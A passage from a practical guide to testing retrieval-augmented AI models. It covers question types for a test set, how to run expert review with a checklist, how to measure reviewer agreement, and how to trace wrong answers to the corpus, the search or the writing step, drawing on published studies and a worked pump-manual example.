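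Hallucinations appeared in 15 of 39 answers (38%) without the hospital's document and in 5 of 52 (10%) with it. In 4 of those 5 cases, the document had no information on the question. Calculating the hallucination rate for such questions would require knowing how many of the 52 the document didn't cover. If it was eight, the assistant hallucinated on half of them and on only 1 of the other 44. A test set built from the document would then have left out all eight and shown a hallucination rate of about 2%.

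The comparison between the two systems is weaker than the percentages suggest. The two groups asked different questions, and the researchers assigned patients in order of arrival instead of at random. The answers also differed in length, averaging 283 words without the document and 91 with it. That is about 1.4 hallucinated answers per thousand words without the document and 1.1 with it, so the shorter answers may account for much of the improvement. Doctors called two of the five hallucinations "alarming" with the document and one of the 15 without it. Those numbers are too small to compare, but they show that an assistant with retrieval can still make alarming mistakes.

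The log may already contain some questions of this kind, and experts can write others before they read the documents. A third method, used in the Minecraft benchmark, is to ask about things newer than the documents. In every case, someone has to search the corpus by hand to confirm that the answer is missing. The most useful questions have a plausible wrong answer elsewhere in the corpus. For example, if the K60 manual gives the lifetime of the relief valve and the K40 manual doesn't, a question about the K40's valve tests whether the assistant will answer with the K60's figure.

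**Questions with a false premise** test whether the assistant will correct the user. They had the worst results overall of the six question types in Wang and colleagues' textbook test. The best examples come from mistakes people really make, which experienced staff can supply. For instance, an engineer who has worked on another maker's pumps might ask why the K40 has two relief valves, when it has one.

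A test set also needs premises that sound false but are true, because an assistant that challenges every surprising premise would do well on a test with only false ones. In the news audit, Portugal's public broadcaster asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Two astronauts had spent about nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days, but Gemini called the idea a misconception and suggested that the user might have got it from science fiction.

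**Questions whose answer depends on time or place** reveal when an assistant uses the wrong source. More than a month after Pope Francis died, three of the four news assistants named him as the current Pope in at least one answer. Copilot did so while giving the date of his death. In another answer, it reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Perplexity wrote that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law neither prohibits nor explicitly permits it.

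Good questions of this type have answers that changed recently or that differ between the places where users work. Legal tests need many of them, and Magesh and colleagues used them for about a third of theirs. But a reader doesn't always notice that a question depends on such details. Lassche and colleagues mention an answer that was right in general but wrong for a customer in nursing, where different laws apply. So the expert has to write down the date, place and type of user for which the expected answer holds.

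**Questions that need several documents** are hard because the search returns only a few passages. Wang and colleagues found that retrieval improved results most on simple questions about a single concept, where one passage is enough. If the engineer asks which of the utility's pumps need a valve test this month, the assistant has to combine every manual with the maintenance records. It may correctly list four of the seven pumps, and nothing in the answer will show that three are missing. Reviewers can catch the omission only if an expert has made the full list in advance.

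The table gives an invented example of each type for the utility's assistant. The older edition of the K40 manual, which is still in the corpus, gives an opening pressure of 12 bar.

| Type | Question | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | "relief valve k40 how often" | Gives 12 months, or 6 months above 80 °C |
| No answer in the corpus | "How many years does the K40's relief valve last?" | Says that the manuals don't give its lifetime |
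| False premise | "Why does the K40 have two relief valves?" | Says that it has one |
| Surprising but true premise | "Why does the K40's valve need twice as many tests in hot water?" | Accepts the premise and cites the 80 °C rule |
| Depends on time | "What pressure should the K40's valve open at?" | Gives 10 bar, from the current edition |
| Depends on place | "Does an inspector have to watch the valve test?" | Asks which country the pump is in, or gives each country's rule |
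| Several documents | "When is the next valve test due on our K40?" | Combines the manual, the water temperature and the date of the last test |
| Follow-up | After two questions about the K60: "and the K40?" | Answers the last question again, for the K40 |

The team should decide on the expected answers before it runs the questions, so that a fluent reply can't influence what counts as correct. It should also report a separate failure rate for each type of question. Suppose the assistant fails on 5% of ordinary questions and 40% of those with no answer in the corpus. Its overall failure rate would be 8.5% if a tenth of the test questions had no answer, and 22.5% if half had none. With separate rates, the team can later weight each type by its share of live questions.

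## Running the expert review

Once the team has its questions and expected answers, experts read what the assistant wrote. Knowing the subject well isn't enough to review the answers reliably. In a study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, ten scientists read a retrieval-augmented system's answers about their own papers. Only one noticed invented details in the answers' references without help, and several more did once they had a checklist. The study's design and results are a good starting point for planning a review.

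### What ten scientists saw and missed

The study's first phase produced a list of error types. Two scientists questioned the system about papers they had written. One asked 28 questions about aeroacoustics, the study of noise from moving air, and the other asked 40 about ways of testing materials without damaging them. They commented on all 68 answers. The scientists and the system's developer then labeled the faults and merits they saw with short descriptive codes, without choosing from a fixed list.

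This produced 49 codes. The experts and the developer both used 20 of them, only the experts used 15 (though the paper's own list of expert-only codes has 14 entries), and only the developer used 14. Only the developer recorded overlooked figures and invented tables, while only the experts recorded wrong notation and misleading omissions. The split probably exaggerates the difference, because it counts "minor omission" as a developer's code and "misleading due to minor omission" as an expert's. Some of the experts' codes were praise, such as "thorough". Even so, a team that leaves the review to its developers is likely to miss some of what experts would notice.

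A third scientist and a specialist in human-computer interaction joined them for three two-hour meetings. The group merged the codes into 20 error patterns in seven categories: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misinterpreted questions, poor synthesis, formatting faults and system failures. They dropped "misleading" as a code because almost any error can mislead.

For the second phase, the researchers recruited ten other scientists at NASA's Langley Research Center, with 10 to 45 years of experience. Each chose three of their own papers and wrote twelve questions: three about each paper and three about all of them together. In a two-hour session, they read the answers for the first time and said aloud what they thought. They first reviewed the answers without a list of error types, then went through a checklist based on the first phase.

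| Error | Experts who noticed it unaided | Further experts with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Misread the question | 8 | 1 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Contradicted itself | 5 | 0 |
| Ignored a whole paper | 1 | 2 |
| Answered a different question | 1 | 2 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented measurements or other figures | 1 | 0 |
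| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

The scientists were good at noticing what the system had misunderstood, where their knowledge helps most, but they often missed invented references, which anyone with a library catalogue could catch. One expert spotted an invented reference by chance because it involved their own name.

The number of additional experts who found false citation details with the checklist is uncertain. The paper's table gives eight, but the text names only five. The total is therefore either nine or six of the ten experts, a large improvement on the one who found them without the checklist.

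The schedule helps explain why so few experts checked the references. They had two hours for twelve answers, or ten minutes for each, including both passes and the conversation about them. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the experts lacked time to verify bibliographic details and didn't know that language models often invent them.

### How the experts tested the system

Many of the experts treated the questions as tests. One made part of a question easy and part very hard, to see how far the system's understanding went. Another wrote misleading questions to see whether the system would agree with them. Across both phases, the experts asked the system to confirm a fact in only 9 of the 188 questions, and to judge whether the research was sound in 29. An engineer's question about when to test a valve is of a much simpler kind.

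The experts compared the answers with their papers, paying close attention to numbers, tables and equations. One checked whether information had come from the main text or from a figure. Several compared the system with commercial chatbots they had used. This comparison can distort a review, because a reviewer who expects little from a small model may mark its answers leniently.

Most of the experts gave the system credit for admitting when it didn't know something. One praised it for saying that it couldn't read a figure instead of guessing the values, calling this "a very virtuous response". Others found such admissions frustrating when they expected a definite answer. The system also sometimes said that information was missing when the paper contained it, so reviewers who like these admissions need to be careful. The codebook has separate labels for proper and wrongful refusals, so reviewers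 have to check which kind each refusal is.

Experts also had second thoughts about their own questions. One remarked that the system had answered differently than expected, "Maybe in part because of the way I asked it." Reviewers should be free to change a label for this reason, but the form should keep the first label and the reason for the change so that others can tell whether the reviewer made a fair correction or rationalized a bad answer.

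Some of the experts asked for full technical detail, while others called the same amount of detail wordy. Because preferences differ, it helps to have reviewers label what an answer contains and comment separately on how satisfied they are.

### Did the checklist make the difference?

The experts always used the checklist second, and the study had no control group that reread the answers without it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from rereading, or from the hour or so the experts had just spent learning how the system tended to fail.

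Rereading seems unlikely to explain the result for citations. A wrong journal name looks the same on a second reading, so the reviewer has to look it up, as the checklist told the experts to do. The checklist also asked about contradictions and invented figures. Five of the ten experts had not reported a contradiction in the open review, and nine had not reported an invented figure, but none of them found one with the checklist. If rereading were the main cause, the gains should have been spread more evenly across error types, though there may have been few contradictions and invented figures left to find.

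*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) also gives a little evidence on second looks. Specialists checked claims in AI-written research reports, then reconsidered their verdicts after seeing those of an AI checker. The researchers had planted some claims whose correct labels they knew. For 11% of these, both the specialist and the AI checker were wrong at first, and the specialists corrected none of them on the second look. This isn't a clean test of rereading either, since the AI checker's agreement may have reassured them.

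A better test would be to give half the reviewers the checklist for the second pass and have the other half reread the answers for the same length of time. The utility could do this during its own review at almost no extra cost.

The study has other limits:

- **It counts people, not errors.** An expert who found one false reference counts the same as an expert who found ten. The figures therefore don't give the share of errors that experts caught.
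- **The sample is small.** The two experts who noticed redirection only with the checklist could easily have been none or four in another group of ten.
- **The experts had written the papers.** They could recognise a misreading from memory, which an engineer reading someone else's pump manual often can't. Authors may also object when an answer leaves out what they consider their main achievement, even if the user didn't need it.
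- **The model was old and fairly small.** The researchers needed one that would run on their own computers and chose Mixtral-8x7B. A current assistant may invent fewer references, which would give a citation check less to find.

A checklist is still a reasonable idea, but these limits mean a team shouldn't expect its own reviewers to go from one in ten to nine in ten.

### Why careful reviewers miss errors

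People rarely open references. In a user study of several AI systems, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that participants clicked on references or hovered over them to see a preview less than 25% of the time on every system, yet were mostly satisfied with the answers. Professional reviewers seem to skip checks too. *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed 30 peer reviewers, of whom 23 said they don't check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a submission of containing fake ones. Interviews with peer reviewers in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) suggest that many citations go unchecked because reviewers lack the time or expertise, and that some reviewers concentrate on the citations they consider most important.

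References can make a bad answer more convincing. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academics judged chatbot answers over three rounds. They tended to reward long answers and long lists of sources, regardless of the sources' quality. They also mixed up the criteria on the form, for example by lowering an answer's correctness score because it lacked depth. In the last round, the researchers asked about changes in a UNESCO charter that doesn't exist. Gemini's answer noted this but listed changes anyway, and none of the three academics objected. They studied communication and technology and were not specialists in every subject the questions covered, but they knew the study was about errors.

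Specialists can also misjudge claims in their own field. In Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues' study, the participants were doctoral students who had published on the subjects of the reports, and on their first pass they labelled only 60.8% of the planted claims correctly. They reported high confidence and knew that their full payment depended on passing hidden tests.

The specialists got 56 of the 143 planted claims wrong. Someone who rejected every claim would have got only 23 wrong, a score of 84%, because the researchers had altered the other 120 to make them false. Even if the specialists' errors included all 23 genuine claims, they must have accepted at least 33 false ones. Their task was harder than checking a manual, because they had to compare each claim with the wider scientific literature. The result still shows that a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have missed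 something.

Checking at this level is also slow. The project took more than 400 hours to check 944 claims, including later rounds of rechecking, or at least 25 minutes per claim. In a pilot, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues saw that people checked the first several claims carefully but became less careful over long sessions.

Experts can stop taking part in a review if the work is too tedious. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, spent 12 weeks with a university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The team asked teaching consultants to read whole conversations, decide which criteria applied, and give a score and a reason for each. The consultants found this so tedious that the developers took over the scoring. The developers believed they had learned how the experts would judge, but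 the 29 codes that only one side used in the first phase of Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study are a reason to doubt this.

### Preparing the session

**Reviewers should specialize in the narrow subject they are checking.** In Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues' pilot, a specialist in one area of language-model research was slower and made more mistakes when checking a report on another. Senior researchers often knew the field broadly but were less familiar with the details. The utility should therefore look for the engineer who services the K-series pumps, who may not be the head of engineering. If the questions also cover inspection law, someone else should review those answers.

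**Reviewers shouldn't know which product or version wrote an answer.** They also shouldn't see any automated verdict on it. The physicians who judged answers about health records in *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026) had none of this information. Someone who isn't reviewing can give every answer a code and keep the key, as the manager did in Oliveira and colleagues' study. That person should also remove logos and distinctive layout but leave the citations exactly as the assistant wrote them, because reviewers are also checking their form.

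**Reviewers should get the sources without an AI's opinion of them.** *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 162 members of the public judged answers that an AI had extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article to help them, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had an explanation written by an AI.

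| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The last row follows from the two above it. Both percentages include the right answers that people accepted. The share of correct judgements also includes the wrong answers they caught, while the share accepted includes the wrong answers they missed. If *d* is the share of wrong answers caught, then

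correct − accepted = 0.3 × *d* − 0.3 × (1 − *d*)

and so *d* = ½ + (correct − accepted) / 0.6. For the AI explanations, this gives 0.5 − 0.057/0.6, or about 0.41.

People who saw AI explanations missed more than half of the wrong answers, even though overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups. The experiment was an unfavorable test of explanations, because the researchers had instructed the AI to justify every answer, right or wrong. An AI that gave arguments for and against each answer might mislead people less, and experts might be harder to persuade than the public.

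The three paragraphs worked well for simple facts. For lists and summaries, people with the full article did significantly better than those with AI explanations. They also did somewhat better than those with the three paragraphs, but that difference could be due to chance. A reviewer of the K40 answers should therefore have the retrieved passages for speed and the complete manuals for anything the passages leave out.

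**Reviewers should work in short blocks, and each should get the answers in a different random order.** One consultant in Szymanski and colleagues' study, who was writing practice conversations, worked for 15 to 20 minutes at a time because the prompts became repetitive. That is one person doing a different task, so a team should time its own reviewers on a few answers before fixing a schedule. If all the reviewers used the same order, they would be tired when they reached the same answers.

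The review form can help detect fatigue if it records the time and order of each label. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9. Runs of five or more became more common in the batches where agreement fell most. If an engineer marks fifteen answers in a row as "supported", the organiser should have someone recheck a few of them. The answers may all have been good, which is another reason to shuffle them.

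### The open review and the checklist review

The open review comes first because a list of errors draws reviewers' attention to the errors on it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues found several new error types through open review, including invented equations and false technical properties. Their checklist did not cover these because nobody had seen them in the first phase.

The reviewer first sees only the answer on the form and writes down which question it seems to answer. This covered-question test for redirection has to come before the reviewer reads the real question. The reviewer then reads that question and finishes the open review, marking anything that seems wrong with a few words about why. Once these notes are saved, the reviewer records any findings from the checklist in a separate column so that the team can see what the checklist added.

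One of the teaching consultants wanted to see the checklist before the session. Sending it to reviewers in advance would spoil the open review, so the organiser can hold the two reviews on different days and send the checklist in between. This also makes each session shorter.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues report that their own checklist tired the experts. They describe it as having 34 questions, though the printed version has 31. Many of these concern grammar, logical flow and conciseness. A review of off-topic and fabricated answers can do without them, especially as eight of the ten experts complained about wordiness unprompted. This shorter list keeps the checks that experts tended to skip, adds one for refusals, and starts with citations while reviewers are fresh:

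| | Question | Where to look for the K40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does every cited document exist, with the title, author and date given? | The corpus, then the maker's website |
| 2 | Do the cited pages, sections, tables and figures exist? | The manual's contents page, then the page itself |
| 3 | Does the cited passage support the claim, and does it apply here? | The whole section, and the pump named in its heading or on the title page |
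| 4 | Are the numbers, units, terms and abbreviations right? | The manual and the plate on the valve |
| 5 | Is this the question the user asked? | The reviewer's note from the open review |
| 6 | Did the assistant overlook a document or condition that changes the answer? | Service bulletins, and the rule for water above 80 °C |
| 7 | If the assistant says that something is missing, is it? | A search of all the manuals |

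Nobody has tested this version. A team should try it on about ten answers and drop or reword any question that reviewers misunderstand. The first two questions need no engineering knowledge, so an assistant to the expert can answer them in advance and leave the expert more time for the others.

After the checklist, the reviewer assigns the codebook's labels. Every label that records a fault needs a reason and, where possible, the passage that shows the fault. Oliveira and colleagues found good scores next to critical comments, and some scores with no explanation. Without a reason, nobody can tell whether such a score was deliberate or a mistake.

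### Second labels and disagreements

Having two experts label every answer would double the cost, so most teams will do this for only some answers. The organiser should choose these at random before the review begins. If reviewers choose which answers get a second opinion, they will pick the ones they found difficult, and agreement will look worse than it is. Answers with a fault graded as dangerous should also get a second reviewer, but the team should exclude these extra answers when it calculates agreement.

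The second reviewer should not see the first reviewer's labels. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues tried second reviewers with slightly different specialities, who often deferred to the first reviewer. This raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) also recommends that clinicians work without seeing one another's ratings and that the team decide in advance how to settle disagreements.

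Disagreements will be common. For *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer* (2026), two people compared 200 pairs of answers drawn from different medical handbooks and chose the same label for 146 of them (73%). In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a study of patients with a cancer of the bone marrow, experts labelled 500 items to create an answer key:

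| Outcome | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The experts agreed at once | 326 | 65.2% |
| Another expert settled the disagreement | 143 | 28.6% |
| Left out because experts abstained | 31 | 6.2% |

If two engineers label 40 of the utility's answers and agree as often as these experts did, they will need to discuss about 14 of them further. The hardest questions will probably need the most discussion, since agreement in the myeloma study fell from 83% at the easiest of three difficulty levels to 61% at the hardest.

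Cohen's kappa corrects such percentages for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa can differ greatly between two sets of labels with the same raw agreement. On one group of questions in the myeloma study, the experts agreed 74.6% of the time and kappa was 0.60. On another, from a second set of records, they agreed 75.0% of the time but kappa was only 0.34. Nearly three quarters of the answers in the second group were "False", so two people would often have agreed by chance.

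The same thing will happen with an assistant that seldom fails. Suppose two engineers review 100 answers and each marks 10 as fabricated, but only 5 of those are the same. They agree on 90 answers: the 5 that both marked and the 85 that neither did. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.82, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. The team should also publish the counts, because they show that the engineers disagree on 10 of the 15 suspected fabrications.

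When two reviewers disagree, each first writes down the passage or fact behind their label. This will settle many disputes, for example when one engineer cites a service bulletin the other hadn't seen. If they still disagree, a third expert labels the answer before reading either argument and then decides. Oliveira and colleagues' analysts also judged the answers before reading the evaluators' comments, because an error can seem obvious once someone has pointed it out. A majority vote is simpler, and the physicians who judged the health-record answers used one, but two reviewers who missed a footnote can outvote the one who read it.

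Some disagreements have no right answer. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* gives the example that doctors can reasonably differ on whether a clinical note is complete enough, and recommends recording the disagreement. Two engineers might likewise disagree about whether an answer on testing the relief valve should mention draining the pump. If the same disagreement keeps coming up, the codebook probably needs a new rule, and the team should relabel earlier answers to match. Disputed answers should stay in the data as "unresolved", because leaving them out would remove many of the hardest cases and could make the assistant look better than it is.

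The record for each disputed answer should contain both original labels, the final label, the reason, the date and the codebook version. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues keep a similar history for their benchmark and require anyone who proposes a new label to supply evidence for it. The team should calculate agreement from the original labels, because almost everyone will agree after the discussion.

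## Tracing a failure to its cause

Once experts agree that an answer is bad, the team has to find out why, because each cause needs a different fix. Suppose the assistant wrongly says that the K40's relief valve opens at 12 bar. The engineer would see the same answer whether the search returned an old edition of the manual, the search found nothing useful, or the model garbled the correct figure.

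### Four questions in order

A reviewer can find where an answer first went wrong by asking four questions. Answering them requires the assistant's log, which should show what the assistant searched for, which passages it retrieved and what it wrote.

| Question | If not, the fault lies in |
|---|---|
| Is the correct answer in the corpus? | The corpus |
| Did the search deliver it to the model? | The search |
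| Does the answer cite the passage that contains it? | The choice among retrieved passages |
| Does the answer report that passage correctly? | The writing |

For the first question, the reviewer should look at the text the software extracted from the documents, because it may differ from the originals. When their system missed results printed in a table, Martin-Boyle and colleagues suspected that the search couldn't fully read the table.

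For the second, a passage on the right subject isn't enough. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call passages sufficient if someone could construct a plausible answer from them. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If another passage says that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the two together are sufficient. Sufficient passages can still be wrong, as with the old K40 manual's figure of 12 bar.

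If the passage never reached the model, the reviewer should find out where it got lost:

- The query may have been bad. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) separates searches that fail despite a valid query from those that never had a fair chance, for instance because the query named the wrong thing.
- The software may have split the document badly. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The search missed the passage with the answer because it said only "the country".
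- A later step may have dropped the passage. In another of their examples, the search found a defendant's eight-year sentence, but the reranking step scored that passage too low to pass on. The assistant then said that the four years given to a defendant in another case was the longer sentence.

The answer to the third question is only a clue, since models sometimes cite passages they didn't rely on. The fourth question is the claim-by-claim check described earlier. In one example from Leung and colleagues, an answer failed this check because the assistant had added two numbers from the passages and reported a company's debt reduction as $50 million instead of $30 million.

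The first "no" marks the earliest fault. Leung and colleagues recorded that fault for each failure because early errors cause later ones. They labelled 406 answers that an automated check had marked as wrong and found that only 377 were, so it helps to confirm a failure before looking for its cause. They traced 77 of the 377 (20%) to splitting the documents, 161 (43%) to the search, 46 (12%) to reranking and 93 (25%) to writing the answer. Three quarters of the failures therefore began before the model wrote anything. These figures come from one system that the researchers had not tuned, and exclude faults in the corpus.

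They then changed how the system split documents and gave the model more passages. Out of 3,108 questions, the number answered wrongly fell from 832 to 534. The number of errors their software attributed to the writing step barely changed, from 272 to 288, which makes sense because they had not altered that step.

Reviewers should also record any faults that follow the first. If the search misses a passage and the model invents an answer, a better search may fix this case, but the model will invent an answer again the next time a passage is missing.

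Tracing a failure usually takes both a developer and a domain expert. Leung and colleagues did the labelling themselves because it requires knowing what each part of the system does. Cheng, Wang and colleagues interviewed seven specialists who use language models for *RAGTrace* (2025), and six had no clear understanding of how retrieval-augmented systems retrieve information. But a developer may not notice that a retrieved passage is about the wrong subject. In an example from *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025), an assistant wrongly said that a university assignment had no word limit. A human expert saw that the retrieved documents were about other courses, while GPT-4o, asked to explain the failure, only restated that the answer was wrong.

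### Reruns that test a diagnosis

A log shows what happened, but confirming a cause means changing one thing and asking again, several times for each version.

The most useful rerun replaces the retrieved passages with the right one, chosen by hand. If the answer becomes correct, the model can use that passage alone, and the fault probably lies in the search or the choice among passages. If the answer stays wrong, the fault lies in how the model writes the answer. *EvalMem* (2026), a method for diagnosing AI memory systems, likewise compares the system's actual answer with one written from the right evidence and with a reference answer.

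In a variation, the team adds the right passage to the others instead of replacing them. If the model succeeds with the passage alone and fails with the full set, the other passages are probably distracting it. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that better retrieval did not always produce better answers, possibly because extra evidence makes the answer harder to write. The team can look for the distracting passage by removing passages one at a time. *RAGExplorer* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets a developer remove a passage and immediately see the new answer.

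The right documents don't guarantee a good answer. For *MSRS* (2025), two people reviewed 20 summaries that GPT-4o had written from hand-picked records of meetings. Three of the summaries showed some misunderstanding of the question, and two contained hallucinations.

Rerunning the question without any passages shows how the model answers from its training alone. If the same wrong figure comes back, the passages probably weren't its source. If the answer becomes correct, the passages were making it worse. This test is also worth running on correct answers, because a correct answer doesn't prove that the search worked. In Joren and colleagues' study, the leading models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the passages were insufficient.

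Finally, asking the full question in a new conversation tests for drift.

### Two failures from the pump manuals

The engineer asked how often to test the K40's relief valve, but the how-to answer explained how to test it. Suppose the engineer had already asked how to test three other parts, and the log shows that the assistant turned the new question into the search "K40 relief valve test procedure". The search returned Section 9.3, on how to test the valve, as the first result and didn't return Section 9.2, which gives the interval. The answer is in the corpus but never reached the model, so the fault is in the search, specifically in the query, which left out "how often".

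The nine-month answer gave a false interval and cited section 14.3, which doesn't exist. Suppose it was the first question in its conversation. The log shows that section 9.2 reached the model in sixth place, so the search worked, but the answer cites something else. The team reruns both questions ten times in each version, with these invented results:

| Version | How-to question: correct answers | Nine-month question: correct answers |
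|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Section 9.2 only | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Section 9.2 added to the other passages | 9 of 10 | Already there |
| No passages | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 (seven said "9 months") |
| No dialogue history | 9 of 10 | No history to remove |

The assistant answers the how-to question correctly when the team removes the conversation history, which confirms that earlier turns spoiled the query. It also answers correctly when the team supplies section 9.2, which confirms that the model can write the answer once it has the passage. The team should therefore change how the assistant rewrites questions.

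The model answers the nine-month question correctly only when section 9.2 is the only passage it receives. With no passages, it usually answers nine months, so the figure probably comes from its training data, perhaps from another maker's manual. The team could give the model fewer passages and block any answer that cites a nonexistent section. It should then rerun the whole test set, because having fewer passages might worsen answers to questions that need several documents.

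### Tracing tools and their limits

RAGTrace, a tool from Cheng and colleagues, lets users do much of this work on one screen. It sorts questions by the likely cause of failure: a failed search, an ambiguous prompt, an error in writing the answer, or a faulty source or reference answer. It also links names in an answer to the passages that support them, and users can swap passages to see how the answer changes. In the paper's example, a user asks for the name of the dog in *Tom and Jerry*. The tool shows that a passage about the dog, Spike, exists but ranks too low, and a different search method moves it up.

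Eleven people tried RAGTrace and rated their satisfaction with it at an average of 6.2 out of 7. Nobody independently checked the repairs they made, so the study does not show that the tool led them to the right causes.

Tracing a failure is harder when an assistant searches several times, because each search depends on what the last one found. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, planted false facts in the results of a known search, let the assistant continue, and tested ways of finding the faulty step. In 51 failures that began at the second search, a language model that read the log identified the right step 49% of the time. Repairing one search at a time and rerunning only the final answer succeeded 59% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. When the assistant also redid its later searches after each repair, the success rate fell to 14%. All these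 methods had access to the correct answer. A team with such an assistant should therefore treat even a confirmed diagnosis as provisional until the repair works on other questions.

### Tracing 800 medical answers

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, followed medical answers from search to citation to text. They used 200 questions, half from real patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, each answered every question with and without retrieval, which gave 800 answers. Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 judgements. Nine were medical students, who assessed the passages and citations. The other nine were doctors in specialist training, who judged the answers without knowing which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval.

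The researchers defined what each answer needed with **must-have statements**, each a single fact essential to an adequate answer. The 200 questions had 1,924 of these statements, almost ten each. Clinicians had already marked them for the patient questions. For the exam questions, GPT-4o selected them from experts' explanations, and a medical student who checked 293 statements agreed with 81% of its decisions. The standard for the exam questions therefore depends partly on GPT-4o's selections.

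A passage counted as relevant if it supported at least one must-have statement, even partially. For the top *k* passages that a search returns:

- **Precision@*k*** = relevant passages among the top *k* / *k*
- **Coverage@*k*** = must-have statements that at least one of the top *k* passages supports / all must-have statements
- **Miss@*k*** = questions with no relevant passage among the top *k* / all questions

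The researchers calculated Precision@5 and Coverage@5 for each question, then averaged them over all questions. The question of how often to test the K40's relief valve has two must-have statements: every 12 months, and every 6 months above 80 °C. Suppose the search returns five passages, and two give the 12-month interval but none mentions hot water. Precision@5 is 40%, Coverage@5 is 50%, and the question doesn't count as a miss. A third passage repeating the 12-month interval would raise precision to 60% without improving coverage, and an engineer with water at 95 °C would still get the wrong interval.

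Kim and colleagues gave the models 16 passages per question, from a corpus that included medical articles, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia:

| | Patient questions | Exam questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision@16 | 28.1% | 15.5% | 21.8% |
| Miss@16 | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Coverage@16 | 53.6% | 27.8% | 40.7% |

The researchers point out that the evidence needed to answer a medical question may not resemble the question. A search can also match the wrong meaning of a word. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer.

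The models also chose badly among the passages they received:

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Citation precision: share of cited passages that were relevant | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Citation recall: share of relevant passages that the answers cited | 48.5% | 27.4% |
| Share of references that came from no retrieved passage | 11.1% | 34.5% |
| Share of those references that checkers could not verify as real | 13.3% | 77.2% |

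The last row covers only a subset that the researchers checked by hand. In one answer, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that used that dose but did not examine its safety.

Retrieval did not improve the answers overall. The share of answers in which every statement was factual fell from 68% without retrieval to 62% with it for GPT-4o, and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. GPT-4o's drop was 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed less about factuality than about any other judgement. The study is therefore better evidence that retrieval failed to help than that it did harm.

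The researchers also compared how fully the answers covered the must-have statements with and without retrieval, depending on what had happened to the evidence:

| Evidence for the statement | GPT-4o: without → with retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B: without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| The search found it and the answer cited it | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
| The search found it but the answer did not cite it | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
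| The search did not find it | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

The first two rows differ partly because of the grouping, since an answer that omits a fact is unlikely to cite a passage about it. The third row doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that the models, especially Llama, left out facts they would have given without retrieval.

### What better searches changed

Kim and colleagues then tried to repair both weaknesses. To improve the search, they had the model answer without retrieval first and used its reasoning as the query. To improve the choice of passages, they trained a filter on the experts' judgements to remove irrelevant ones. They tested this on 2,374 new multiple-choice questions from five medical benchmarks, with nine models, four of which appear here:

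| Model | No retrieval | Conventional retrieval | Better queries and filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% |

Conventional retrieval made six of the nine models less accurate than when they answered from memory. The repairs raised mean accuracy over conventional retrieval for all nine, by 0.4 to 4.5 points. But the two models that were strongest without retrieval, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, still did no better than when they answered from memory.

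Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models already know most of what such benchmarks test, so retrieved passages add little and can mislead. That wouldn't apply to a hospital's own protocols or a utility's pump manuals, which a model is unlikely to have seen in training. Still, the utility should run its test set with retrieval switched off. Any question the assistant answers correctly only without passages is worth tracing.

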